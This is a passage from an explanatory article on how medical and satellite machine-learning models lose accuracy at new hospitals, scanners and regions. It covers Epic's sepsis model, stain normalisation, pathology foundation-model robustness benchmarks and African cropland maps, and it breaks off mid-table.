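Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it first. They compared the sites at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

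| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version of Epic's model largely succeeded in outside tests, with AUCs similar to or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported from its own tests at three sites. It also beat the old version at every outside site, where the old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

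The alert threshold, however, did not transfer between hospitals. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, while Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. A higher AUC didn't guarantee higher precision either. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

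The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a complete blood count, because the model is unreliable in that hour until the count is available. This removed 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory, and part of the difference may reflect how quickly each hospital draws and processes blood. Counting these patients as missed would lower the sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

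Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital than sepsis that develops during a stay. Michigan and Oregon, which had the lower AUCs, contributed only large referral hospitals with sicker patients and longer stays. The alerts were also live during the study. They could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that are part of the definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

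By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### The same sepsis model, scored in different ways

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's AUC can change substantially with the definition of sepsis, even on the same patients. The team ran the second version, trained on local records, in nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system without showing its output to clinicians. Over 198,494 encounters, its AUC was 0.94 with the definition behind a federal quality measure, 0.89 with the one most common in research and 0.85 with the one used for public health surveillance. That spread is nearly as wide as the one between Wong and colleagues' four health systems, so two hospitals that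 use different definitions can't meaningfully compare their AUCs.

They also checked whether the model's predictions merely reflected what doctors had already done, as the first version's partly had. With the research definition, the AUC did not fall when they kept only predictions made before staff ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The new version therefore does better on this check than the old one, but some of its apparent accuracy may still depend on clinicians having already noticed a problem.

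Measured performance also depends on whether results are counted per hospital stay or per prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Most evaluations count each stay once, using the highest score, but nurses and doctors have to deal with every alert. Tuttle and colleagues compared the two approaches on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, using the second version of the model without local tuning. The AUC was 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction, and the number of false alerts for every correct one rose from about 6 to 24. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours to reduce the burden on staff, but simulating this lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alert could suppress a later correct one.

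The AUC of 0.62 is much lower than the 0.75 to 0.85 that Wong and colleagues found when they too counted individual predictions, over a 12-hour window. The lack of local tuning may explain part of the gap, but so may the method. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay and then averaged them. Most sepsis in their hospitals began within 12 hours of admission, and scores above the threshold were also most common early on. Pooling all hours therefore raises the AUC when the model ranks new arrivals above patients who have been there for days, much as recognising Mount Sinai improved the result in the pooled pneumonia test. The study by Tuttle and colleagues is a preprint from one health system, so its exact figures need confirmation elsewhere.

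### Models that held up

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often models fail, because the failure is the reason people write about them. Some models keep most of their accuracy. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUC was 0.88 at academic hospitals, 0.90 at community hospitals and 0.89 at small rural ones, though all nine hospitals belonged to the network that had supplied the training data. Zech and colleagues cite a model for eye disease whose AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 in outside hospital systems. Its agreement with human experts on individual images varied much more, from 65.8% to 91.2%. A model can rank patients well at every site and still often disagree with local experts about how to classify individual images.

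Zech and colleagues found that models performed significantly worse on outside data than on data from their home site in three of five comparisons, and the small number of cases in Indiana may have hidden a drop in the other two. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *DISCERN* that intensive care studies across several databases have found that tests at the home site overstate performance elsewhere. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19.

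### Checks that would have caught these failures

Developers could have detected the pneumonia problem without any outside data. Scoring the pooled model separately at each hospital would have given 0.805 and 0.733 instead of 0.931. Comparing the model with a rule based only on where each X-ray came from would also have revealed the problem, since a model that relies on signs in the lungs should beat that rule by a wide margin. Developers can apply the same comparison to scanners and wards if they have a record of which machine took each image.

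For the COVID-19 models, a table of image sources against diagnoses would have revealed the shortcut, because every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. Subtler cues need a more active search. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small models that can each detect only one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these models can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found both cues in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A negative result rules out only the cues tested. If a particular cue is already suspected, swapping it between images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, shows whether a trained model responds to it.

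A test at another hospital would have caught much of this, but not the shortcuts that exist at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model may learn to recognise the tube, and could then do well at any hospital whose test images include treated patients, but it would fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a tube. Testing only on untreated patients would reveal the problem, even with images from the hospital that supplied the training data.

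Hospitals buying the first sepsis model needed to test it against their own definition of sepsis, using only scores from before a clinician had acted. For the second version, hospitals also have to set their own threshold, count the septic patients who never receive a reliable score, and count alerts as staff will receive them.

All of these checks need enough positive cases, so the test set must be large where the disease is rare. At NIH, where prevalence was near 1%, reducing the margin of error in the AUC to about 0.03 took 22,062 X-rays.

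## Moving a pathology model to another laboratory or scanner

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining a thin, dyed slice of tissue under a microscope. Many laboratories now scan these slides, and models can search the scans for tumours, count dividing cells or estimate whether a cancer will spread. Many of the clues to which hospital a slide came from are differences in colour. Two laboratories can dye tissue from the same tumour in noticeably different shades of purple and pink, and two scanners can record the same slide in different colours.

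These effects are easier to study in pathology than in radiology. A glass slide lasts for years, so researchers can scan it on several machines. They can also have different laboratories stain neighbouring slices from one block of tissue. The patient and the disease stay the same, so a change in the model's output comes almost entirely from the preparation or the scanner. To do this with X-rays, researchers would have to expose each patient to radiation again at every hospital.

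### How a slide gets its colour

Laboratory staff fix the tissue, usually in formalin, to stop it decaying. They embed it in paraffin wax, cut a section 3 to 5 micrometres thick and dye it, most often with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei dark purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. Laboratories differ in their fixation protocols, section thickness, staining procedures and batches of dye, as Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*. Scanners also differ in their resolution and in how they record colour, compress images and process them.

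In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the laboratory and the scanner separately. They took one tumour of each of 14 types and sent one section of every tumour to each of 30 National Health Service laboratories, which stained the sections in their usual way. The team then scanned the slides on three machines, which gave 1,243 usable scans. In a plot of the measured dye colours, the scans grouped mainly by scanner and not by laboratory, but the team did not use this pattern to estimate how much each contributed.

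### Separating the dyes

Most methods for correcting colour start by estimating how much of each dye is in each pixel. They rely on optical density, which measures how much light the tissue absorbs:

OD = −log₁₀(*I* / *I*₀)

Here *I*₀ is the light that passes through clear glass and *I* is the light that passes through the tissue. Optical density is convenient because it is proportional to the amount of dye in the light's path. Suppose a 3-micrometre section lets through 20% of green light, which is an optical density of 0.70. A 4-micrometre section of the same tissue, with the same concentration of dye, has an optical density of 0.93 and lets through 12%.

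The densities of two dyes also add up, so for the red, green and blue channels together

OD = **C** **S**

where **C** contains the colour of each dye (how strongly one unit of it absorbs red, green and blue) and **S** contains the amount of each dye in each pixel. As an illustration, let one unit of haematoxylin have densities of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.29 in red, green and blue, and one unit of eosin 0.07, 0.99 and 0.11. A pixel with one unit of haematoxylin and half a unit of eosin then has densities of 0.685, 1.195 and 0.345. It lets through 21% of red light, 6% of green and 45% of blue, and so looks purple. Software that knows **C** can run the calculation backwards and recover the two amounts from the three densities.

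The difficulty is finding **C**, because it varies between laboratories. The first stain-separation method needed someone to measure it by experiment, according to Yeung, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Stain Consistency Learning*. Macenko and colleagues published a method in 2009 that estimates it from the image itself:

1. Convert every pixel to optical density and discard the nearly transparent ones, which are mostly bare glass.
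2. Treat each remaining pixel as a point in three dimensions, one for each colour channel. With only two dyes, the points lie close to a plane. Singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which points spread out most, identifies that plane.
3. Project the points onto the plane and measure the angle of each one. They form a fan, with pixels of almost pure haematoxylin along one edge, almost pure eosin along the other, and mixtures in between.
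4. Use the directions near the two edges as the colours of the dyes. Taking the 1st and 99th percentiles of the angles stops a few odd pixels from deciding the result.
5. Calculate the amount of each dye in each pixel, rescale the amounts so that their near-maximum matches a reference slide, and rebuild the image using the reference slide's dye colours.

The output has the structure of the new slide and roughly the colours of the reference. The method can go wrong on an image with few nuclei, because the edge of the fan may then be a mixture of stains rather than pure haematoxylin.

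Reinhard's method, from 2001, matches colours without modelling the dyes. It separates an image into brightness and two colour scales, then shifts and stretches each one until its mean and standard deviation match those of the reference image. This is fast and works on any kind of image, but it can distort colours when the two images contain different tissue. If the reference is full of purple nuclei and the new slide is mostly pink connective tissue, the method will shift the pink towards purple.

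Vahadane's method uses the same equation, OD = **C** **S**, but estimates **C** and **S** together. It rules out negative amounts of dye and favours solutions in which most pixels contain mainly one dye. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology*, note that all three methods need reference images that represent the whole dataset in both cell content and staining.

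A newer option is a generative network such as CycleGAN, which alters images so that a second network can't distinguish them from images in the target style. Such a network can match colours closely, but it may also change the shapes of cells. None of these methods reliably restores detail that a scanner has lost through blur, low resolution or compression.

### Varying the colours during training

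These methods are all forms of stain normalisation, which makes slides look more alike. Stain augmentation instead makes the training slides look more varied. The program separates each training image into its dyes, randomly changes their amounts or colours, and rebuilds the image with its original label. Training on the same cells in many shades makes the network less likely to rely on any particular shade. Someone who has bought a finished model can try normalisation, which has to run on every new slide, but only the developer can add augmentation, because it is part of training.

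Yeung and colleagues compared normalisation with augmentation for outlining individual cells in pig hearts. They trained on sections from one heart and tested on three others. The F1 score was 0.736 without correction. Six normalisation methods scored between 0.719 (Macenko) and 0.735 (Reinhard), so none of them helped. Three augmentation methods scored between 0.738 and 0.745. The team's own method, which also penalises the network for giving different answers to two recoloured copies of one image, reached 0.756.

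These gains are small, and the team used the same scanner model for all four hearts, so the colours probably varied less than they would between hospitals. The sections also had a different stain, Masson's trichrome, which uses more than the two dyes that Macenko's method was designed for. But Yeung and colleagues also report little benefit from normalisation and significant gains from augmentation on H&E slides from several sources.

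### Mitosis detectors on three scanners

Pathologists count mitotic figures, which are cells caught in the act of dividing, to judge how aggressive a breast cancer is. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, tested how well an automatic detector copes with a change of scanner. All the slides came from one Dutch hospital, which should have kept differences in staining small. He trained a standard detector on images from one scanner at a time, and also on TUPAC, an older collection from two sources. The F1 scores, averaged over five training runs, were:

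| Trained on | Tested on Hamamatsu XR | Tested on Aperio CS2 | Tested on Hamamatsu S360 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hamamatsu XR | 0.578 | 0.138 | 0.190 |
| Aperio CS2 | 0.390 | 0.751 | 0.433 |
| Hamamatsu S360 | 0.432 | 0.574 | 0.721 |
| TUPAC | 0.553 | 0.613 | 0.404 |

Detectors averaged 0.683 on their own scanner and 0.36 on the other two. (The paper's abstract gives the second figure as 0.325, but its results section and table give 0.36. The fall itself is about 0.325, which may explain the discrepancy.)

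On Aperio images, the detector trained on the XR scored 0.61 below the one trained on the Aperio. On XR images, the detector trained on the Aperio scored only 0.19 below the one trained on the XR, so a single figure for the loss from changing scanners would be misleading. The detector trained on TUPAC averaged 0.52 and did almost as well on XR images as the detector trained on the XR.

The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain because each test set had only ten images and each scanner's images came from different patients. F1 also depends on the cut-off score at which the detector counts a cell as dividing. If a new scanner shifts all the scores up or down, resetting the cut-off might recover part of the loss.

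Aubreville also checked whether he could predict the drop in performance without labelled images. A second network could identify the scanner from the detector's internal features with an error of about 9%, so the features contained information about the scanner. But how easily the scanner could be identified was almost unrelated to the detector's F1 score (a correlation of 0.04). A model can encode which scanner took an image without using it to make predictions, so detecting that information doesn't show how much performance will fall.

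### A second batch from the same tumours

Lin and colleagues had previously trained a network to predict which patients with lung cancer would later develop metastases in the brain, a task at which pathologists do little better than guessing. They then returned to the same blocks of tissue, cut new sections 10 to 20 micrometres from the originals, and stained them in the same laboratory about eight months later. The new batch came out lighter than the first. The comparison covered 154 patients, with separate patients for training and testing. The AUCs were:

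| Trained on | Colour correction | Tested on same batch | Tested on other batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First batch | None | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| First batch | Vahadane | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| First batch | CycleGAN | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Second batch | None | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Second batch | Vahadane | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Second batch | CycleGAN | 0.87 | 0.52 |

When trained on either batch, the network made useful predictions on that batch but performed close to chance on the other. Colour correction with Vahadane's method did not solve this, and Macenko's and Reinhard's methods gave similar results. The first batch still looked darker after Vahadane's correction. CycleGAN brought the colours closer but changed the appearance of the nuclei, which is a serious side effect when the prediction may depend on them. Replacing the network with Prov-GigaPath, a much larger model pretrained on pathology slides,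 did not help either.

Lin and colleagues conclude that both batches contain the information needed to predict metastasis, but that differences in staining prevent a model trained on one batch from using it in the other. This may be right, but the results would look much the same if preparation within each batch happened to differ slightly between patients who did and did not develop metastases, because the network could then have learned a different shortcut from each batch. Each round of testing also had only 36 patients.

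A good score on slides that one laboratory prepared in one day is very weak evidence that a model can predict metastasis. Models that detect tumours are likely to be less fragile, because a tumour is usually much easier to see than a sign of future metastasis.

### The robustness index

Most new pathology models build on a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, in this case up to several million slides without diagnoses. The foundation model converts each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers then train a much smaller classifier on the embeddings for their own task. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that the pretraining methods capture any difference between images, including technical ones. Even a network pretrained on millions of slides may therefore pick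 up differences between hospitals.

In 2021, Howard and colleagues described site-specific signatures in The Cancer Genome Atlas, the archive behind many pathology benchmarks. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen looked for such signatures in the embeddings of ten foundation models, using 2,000 patches from the archive that covered five cancer types and five centres. With embeddings from one of the models, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time.

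The centre a patch came from affected some of the predictions. The team classified each patch by a vote among the patches with the most similar embeddings, then examined the votes behind wrong predictions. If the centre made no difference, about 20% of the patches that voted for the wrong class would come from the same centre as the patch being classified. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest such patches did.

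To compare models, they defined a robustness index. For every patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings, which they called its neighbours, and calculated

original index = (neighbours of the same biological class) / (neighbours from the same centre),

adding up both counts over all patches before dividing. An index above 1 means that biology has more influence than the centre on which patches the model treats as similar. The values ranged from 0.74 for Phikon-v2 to 1.2 for Virchow2, the only model above 1.

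Kömen and colleagues later used a revised index in PathoROB, a public benchmark. The revised version ignores neighbours that match the patch in both class and centre, because they don't show which of the two made them similar. It also ignores those that match in neither. The formula is

PathoROB index = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO counts neighbours of the same class from other centres, and OS counts neighbours of other classes from the same centre. It runs from 0 to 1.

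Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has ten neighbours:

| | From hospital A | From other hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tumour | 4 | 2 |
| Normal tissue | 3 | 1 |

Six neighbours are tumour patches and seven come from hospital A, so the original index is 6/7, or 0.86. The PathoROB index is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40. For the same neighbours, the original index is above 1 exactly when the PathoROB index is above 0.5, so they always agree on whether class or centre has more influence. But the four tumour patches from hospital A count in both the numerator and the denominator of the original index, which pulls it towards 1 and makes the influences of class and centre look more balanced for this patch.

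Both versions also depend on the make-up of the dataset. With two classes and five hospitals, all equally common, neighbours chosen at random would give a PathoROB index of 0.8, because a random neighbour is more likely to share the class than the hospital. With two hospitals instead of five, the index would be 0.5. Either version is therefore only useful for comparing models on the same data.

### What PathoROB found

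PathoROB contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes. Kömen and colleagues tested 20 foundation models on it and found weaknesses in all of them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the robustness index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 in Kömen and colleagues' earlier preprint. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that a classifier could identify the hospital a patch came from with 88% to 98% accuracy, using the models' embeddings.

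Aubreville's results show that such information can be harmless, so the more important finding is that models with a lower index also tended to generalise less well to other hospitals. In one example, a classifier had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue and confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal. The index may be a better guide than Aubreville's measure because it compares the hospital's influence with that of biology, whereas his measure showed only whether the scanner could be recognised.

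The ranking of models seems to hold across datasets. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) introduces a different measure and reports that the measure ranked 20 models in nearly the same order on three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90. However, a model that does well across hospitals may still do badly across scanners.

### The same slides on five scanners

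Thiringer and colleagues scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five scanners from three manufacturers, including two scanners of the same model as a control. They compared 14 networks, 13 pretrained on pathology and one on ordinary photographs. They trained classifiers on top of each network, using slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, to predict tumour grade and the status of three receptors that guide treatment (ER, PR and HER2).

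They first tested whether a network represents two scans of the same slide similarly. For each scan from one scanner, they searched for the most similar scan from another. Between a Philips scanner and a small Grundium scanner, the search found the same slide 81.8% of the time with the network CONCHv1.5 but only 25.8% with Phikon-v2. Between the two scanners of the same model, it was almost perfect with every network. Replacing a scanner with another of the same model is therefore probably a much smaller change than switching manufacturer, although one network, Virchow, still showed a slight difference between the two matching scanners.

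The classifiers' AUCs were mostly similar on all five scanners, although most networks had lower AUCs for tumour grading on the small Grundium scanner. But the predicted probabilities shifted systematically between scanners, so the same slide could score above a fixed threshold on one scanner and below it on another. The team used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement between the decisions for each slide's five scans. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the network and the task.

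A laboratory that checked only the AUC before replacing its scanner would have missed most of this because, as with the sepsis model, the ranking of cases transferred much better than the threshold. A new threshold for the new scanner could correct a uniform shift in the probabilities, but not changes in the order of the slides.

High agreement between scanners does not always mean that a model is good. The network pretrained on photographs gave similar features to different scans of the same slide, but only because it gave similar features to all slides. Its HER2 predictions were also fairly consistent, probably because only 8.8% of the tumours were positive and it could predict "negative" nearly every time.

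The results also partly conflict with findings on differences between hospitals. Virchow2 had the highest index in de Jong and colleagues' tests but was among the worst networks at keeping the same slides close together across scanners. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a correlation of 0.692 between the size of a model's training data and its robustness in PathoROB, whereas Thiringer and colleagues found no simple relationship with size. The tests differ in many ways. PathoROB compares patches from different patients whose slides differ in fixation, staining and scanner, while the Stockholm study compares whole slides and changes only the scanner. Someone replacing a scanner should therefore give more weight to a scanner test than to a model's PathoROB index.

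The two most consistent networks in Stockholm, CONCH and CONCHv1.5, were pretrained on images with captions. Neither was among the most accurate in the prediction tasks, but the differences in AUC between the leading networks were mostly within the margin of error. A laboratory that expects to change scanners may be better off with a more consistent network, even if its measured accuracy is slightly lower.

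### Sarcomas from many laboratories

Chai and colleagues measured the loss on a difficult diagnostic task, telling apart 14 types of sarcoma and similar-looking conditions. They trained classifiers on slides that the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital in London had stained itself. They tested them on other slides from that laboratory and on 813 slides from the hospital's archive, most of which other hospitals had stained. The same type of scanner digitised both sets. Accuracy, averaged over the 14 diagnoses, was:

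| Model | Stained in-house | Stained mostly elsewhere | Fall in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | 6.2 |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | 6.3 |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% | 9.7 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% | 17.4 |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% | 17.5 |
| ResNet50 (no pathology pretraining) | 82.1% | 46.6% | 35.5 |

The six foundation models' scores fell much less than ResNet50's, which is good evidence that pathology pretraining helps. But the foundation models differed widely on the other slides, and their in-house scores were a poor guide to this. Path Foundation and CONCH-v1.5 were only one point behind Virchow in-house but about 12 points behind it on the other slides. CONCH-v1.5 was also one of the most consistent networks in the Stockholm scanner study, so a model that is consistent across scanners may still perform poorly on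 slides from other laboratories.

Staining may not explain the whole fall in accuracy. Specialist hospitals often receive slides from elsewhere for a second opinion, so these may have been harder cases. But unfamiliar slides did cause part of the fall, since training on similar ones reduced it. When the team added 121 slides from the archive collection to the 835 in the training set, accuracy on the 813 test slides rose significantly for UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5, Path Foundation and ResNet50. The changes for Virchow, TITAN and PRISM were not significant. However, UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5 and Path Foundation became slightly less accurate on in-house slides.

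In a separate experiment, Chai and colleagues trained each classifier on scans from one of three machines, using eight cases of each diagnosis, all stained in-house. They then tested every classifier on Aperio scans. TITAN and UNI-v2 did about equally well whichever scanner had supplied the training images, but CONCH-v1.5, Virchow and PRISM did noticeably worse after training on another manufacturer's scans. The Stockholm results would have suggested the opposite for CONCH-v1.5. These classifiers had only about 112 training slides and a different task, so robustness may depend on the classifier and its training data as much as on the foundation model.

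### A tumour segmenter that held up

Some pathology models lose very little accuracy when the scanner changes. Skrede, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images across multiple cancer types*, trained a model to outline tumours on slides. They measured its accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area that both the model and a pathologist mark as tumour, divided by the sum of the areas each marks. A score of 100% means the outlines are identical. On colorectal cancer slides scanned on five different machines, the mean score ranged from 82.9% to 84.6%, although the model had trained on images from only two of them.

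This is strong evidence that a change of scanner need not cause a large loss of performance. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance and tested the final model on patients from outside the training data. Two pathologists' outlines of the same breast tumours had a mean Dice score of 77%, so the differences between scanners were small compared with those between experts.

The model had the advantage of training on 20,270 images from 4,305 patients with four types of cancer, including scans of every tissue section from both scanners. It therefore trained on the same tissue in two sets of colours with the same correct outline, much as it would with augmentation, except that the differences came from real scanners. The task may also be less sensitive to these differences, because a tumour usually covers a large area and the model works on a reduced image in which each pixel is one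 micrometre wide. Aubreville's detectors had to find single dividing cells, where a small change in sharpness or contrast probably matters more.

The five-scanner test did not cover changes in staining, because the researchers' laboratory in Oslo had prepared all the colorectal slides. But the model also had a mean score above 83% on four collections from The Cancer Genome Atlas, whose slides other laboratories had prepared and scanned.

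The model found no tumour in 108 of 332 scans from a set of early bladder cancers. Surgeons had removed these tumours in small fragments, and the final processing step discarded small or faint regions. A laboratory that tested only for differences in colour would have missed this problem and approved the model. Skrede and colleagues found that lowering the cut-offs in that step raised the mean score on this set to as much as 89%, but they warn that doing so would probably produce more false positives elsewhere.

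### Making foundation models less sensitive

A deployer can correct the images or the embeddings without retraining the foundation model. Kömen and colleagues tested stain normalisation on the images and batch correction on the embeddings, which removes systematic differences between centres. These methods reduced the errors caused by hospital differences but did not eliminate them, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that some errors remained even when the team combined the two. Batch correction also needs enough slides from the new hospital to estimate how its embeddings differ. If that hospital has more cancer patients than the others, the correction could remove part of that real difference along with the technical one.

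Developers can also retrain the foundation model on matched images, which show the same tissue under different conditions. The public datasets PLISM and SCORPION supply such images. PLISM varies both the stain and the scanner, and SCORPION, which Ryu and colleagues released in 2025, contains patches from 48 slides scanned on five machines. Contrastive fine-tuning moves embeddings of the same tissue closer together and embeddings of different tissue further apart. This can make the model less dependent on colour and sharpness while preserving its ability to distinguish tissues.

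*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the PathoROB index of every model tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366. Most models ended up near 0.9, so the weaker ones gained the most. The study also used PLISM to test whether a model could find the same tissue among 256 candidates from another scanner or stain. Training excluded the scanners and stains used in this test but not the tissue, so the test is weaker evidence about performance on new patients.

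After fine-tuning, every model's neighbouring embeddings were slightly less likely to belong to the same biological class on the data from The Cancer Genome Atlas. This loss was small compared with the gain in the index, but a classifier for a subtle task might depend on the lost detail.

The index will become less informative as developers try to score well on it. BIFOLD names several new models and comparison sites that already report PathoROB results. If developers use the index to choose which version of a model to release, the final score will make the model look somewhat better than it is. Results on scanners, hospitals and diagnoses that were not used in that choice are better evidence.

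Other approaches are less well tested:

- Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained a small add-on to a foundation model using strong image augmentation. The resulting embeddings contained fewer signs of which dataset an image came from.
- H0-mini is a small network trained to imitate a larger one, H-Optimus-0, while being less sensitive to such differences. In the Stockholm study its decisions agreed across scanners more often than those of the larger network, but its probabilities still shifted.
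- *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applies fine-tuning to ten foundation models and uses PathoROB to evaluate them.

For a laboratory planning a specific move, adding local slides to the final classifier's training data is the approach with the most direct evidence. It needs far less computing than retraining a foundation model, and in the sarcoma study 121 slides were enough to clearly improve several models. The main difficulty is obtaining reliable diagnoses for the slides.

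### Comparing two scanners before a switch

A laboratory that is replacing its scanner can do much of the Stockholm experiment itself by scanning existing slides on both machines, running the model on both sets of scans, and comparing the results slide by slide. This doesn't require new diagnoses, because any difference between two scans of one slide comes from the scanner. If 12 of 200 slides cross the decision threshold, the switch would change about 6% of decisions on similar slides, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 10%. If most of the slides cross in the same direction, a new threshold may fix much of the problem. Scanning some slides twice on the old machine shows how much of the difference is ordinary variation between scans.

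The slides should include small samples, faint staining and rare diagnoses as well as typical cases. The laboratory also needs known diagnoses for at least some of the slides, because a model can give the same wrong answer on both scanners.

Testing a change of laboratory takes more work, because rescanning does not reproduce differences in fixation or staining. The new laboratory can stain neighbouring sections from existing blocks, as in Chai and colleagues' experiment, but this tests only its staining and scanning, not its fixation. Where that isn't possible, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models*, propose recolouring slides to match measured staining conditions and recording how the model's performance changes. This can show which colours make the model perform worse, but only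 slides that the new laboratory has fixed, cut and stained itself will include all the differences the model will meet there.

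## Moving a satellite model to another region or a later year

Satellites photograph almost all of the Earth's land, but the labels needed to train a model come from far fewer places. Surveyors and annotators have covered some countries densely and others hardly at all, so most large maps made with machine learning include regions where the model had few or no training examples. Huang, Bradbury and colleagues (2020) noted that most tests of neural networks on overhead images used images from roughly the same places as the training set.

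### What differs between places and years

The same kind of object can look different from above in different regions. *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of houses in the United States and Egypt, which differ in architecture, street layout and surroundings. Farmland varies too. A large rectangular field is easy to outline, but many African farmers work small, irregular plots mixed with trees and fallow land. In January, maize in Zambia is green while most fields in northern Europe are bare or dormant, so a rule based on when European crops turn green will fail in Zambia.

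The air, the sun and the camera also affect the pixels. Haze brightens an image, especially in the blue bands, and a low sun lengthens shadows. Satellites differ in resolution and in the bands of light they record, and agencies change their processing software over the years. The European Space Agency (ESA) supplies images from its Sentinel-2 satellites in two versions. Level-1C records the light that reaches the satellite, haze included, while Level-2A estimates how much light the ground reflects. A model trained on one version may do badly on the other.

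Sparse labels make these problems worse, because the model has little local data to learn from and nobody can reliably measure its errors.

### Telling region and year apart

FMoW-WILDS, the land-use dataset in the WILDS collection, has 523,846 satellite images from 2002 to 2018. Suppose a developer trains a land-use model on European images from before 2014, tests it on African images from 2016, and finds that accuracy has fallen from 80% to 50%. Either the region or the year could be responsible. Two more tests would help to separate them, as in this invented example:

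| | Earlier years | Later years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training region | 80% | 74% |
| New region | 62% | 50% |

The model loses 18 points when only the region changes, 6 when only the year changes, and 30 when both change, more than the 24 expected from adding the separate losses. The change of region therefore accounts for 18 to 24 points and the change of year for 6 to 12, so labels from the new region would probably help more than newer images of the old one. Some of the loss may come from harder cases in the new region, and training a model there is the only way to check this.

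Koh and colleagues tested on later years and scored each continent separately. To study geography alone, Zhang and colleagues kept only images from 2016 and 2017. They also compared countries instead of continents, because places within one continent can differ a lot.

Region and year are harder to separate in poverty mapping, where a model estimates household wealth from satellite images. WILDS includes a version of the African data that Yeh and colleagues used in 2020, with whole countries held out for testing. But countries run household surveys in different years, so the held-out countries may differ in survey year as well as region. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) matched surveys from 2010 to 2019 with images from 2019 and saw no clear relationship between the time gap and accuracy, though with only ten countries they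 could have missed a moderate effect.

### Eleven maps of African cropland

Agencies that monitor food supplies use cropland maps to decide which pixels to watch. Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues (2023), in *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, compared 11 public maps with 3,386 reference points in eight countries. At least two people labelled each point without knowing what the maps showed there, and the team kept only the points on which they agreed. The F1 scores for cropland, for five of the maps and for the average, were:

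| Country | WorldCover | GLAD | Digital Earth Africa | Esri | Dynamic World | Average of all maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kenya | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
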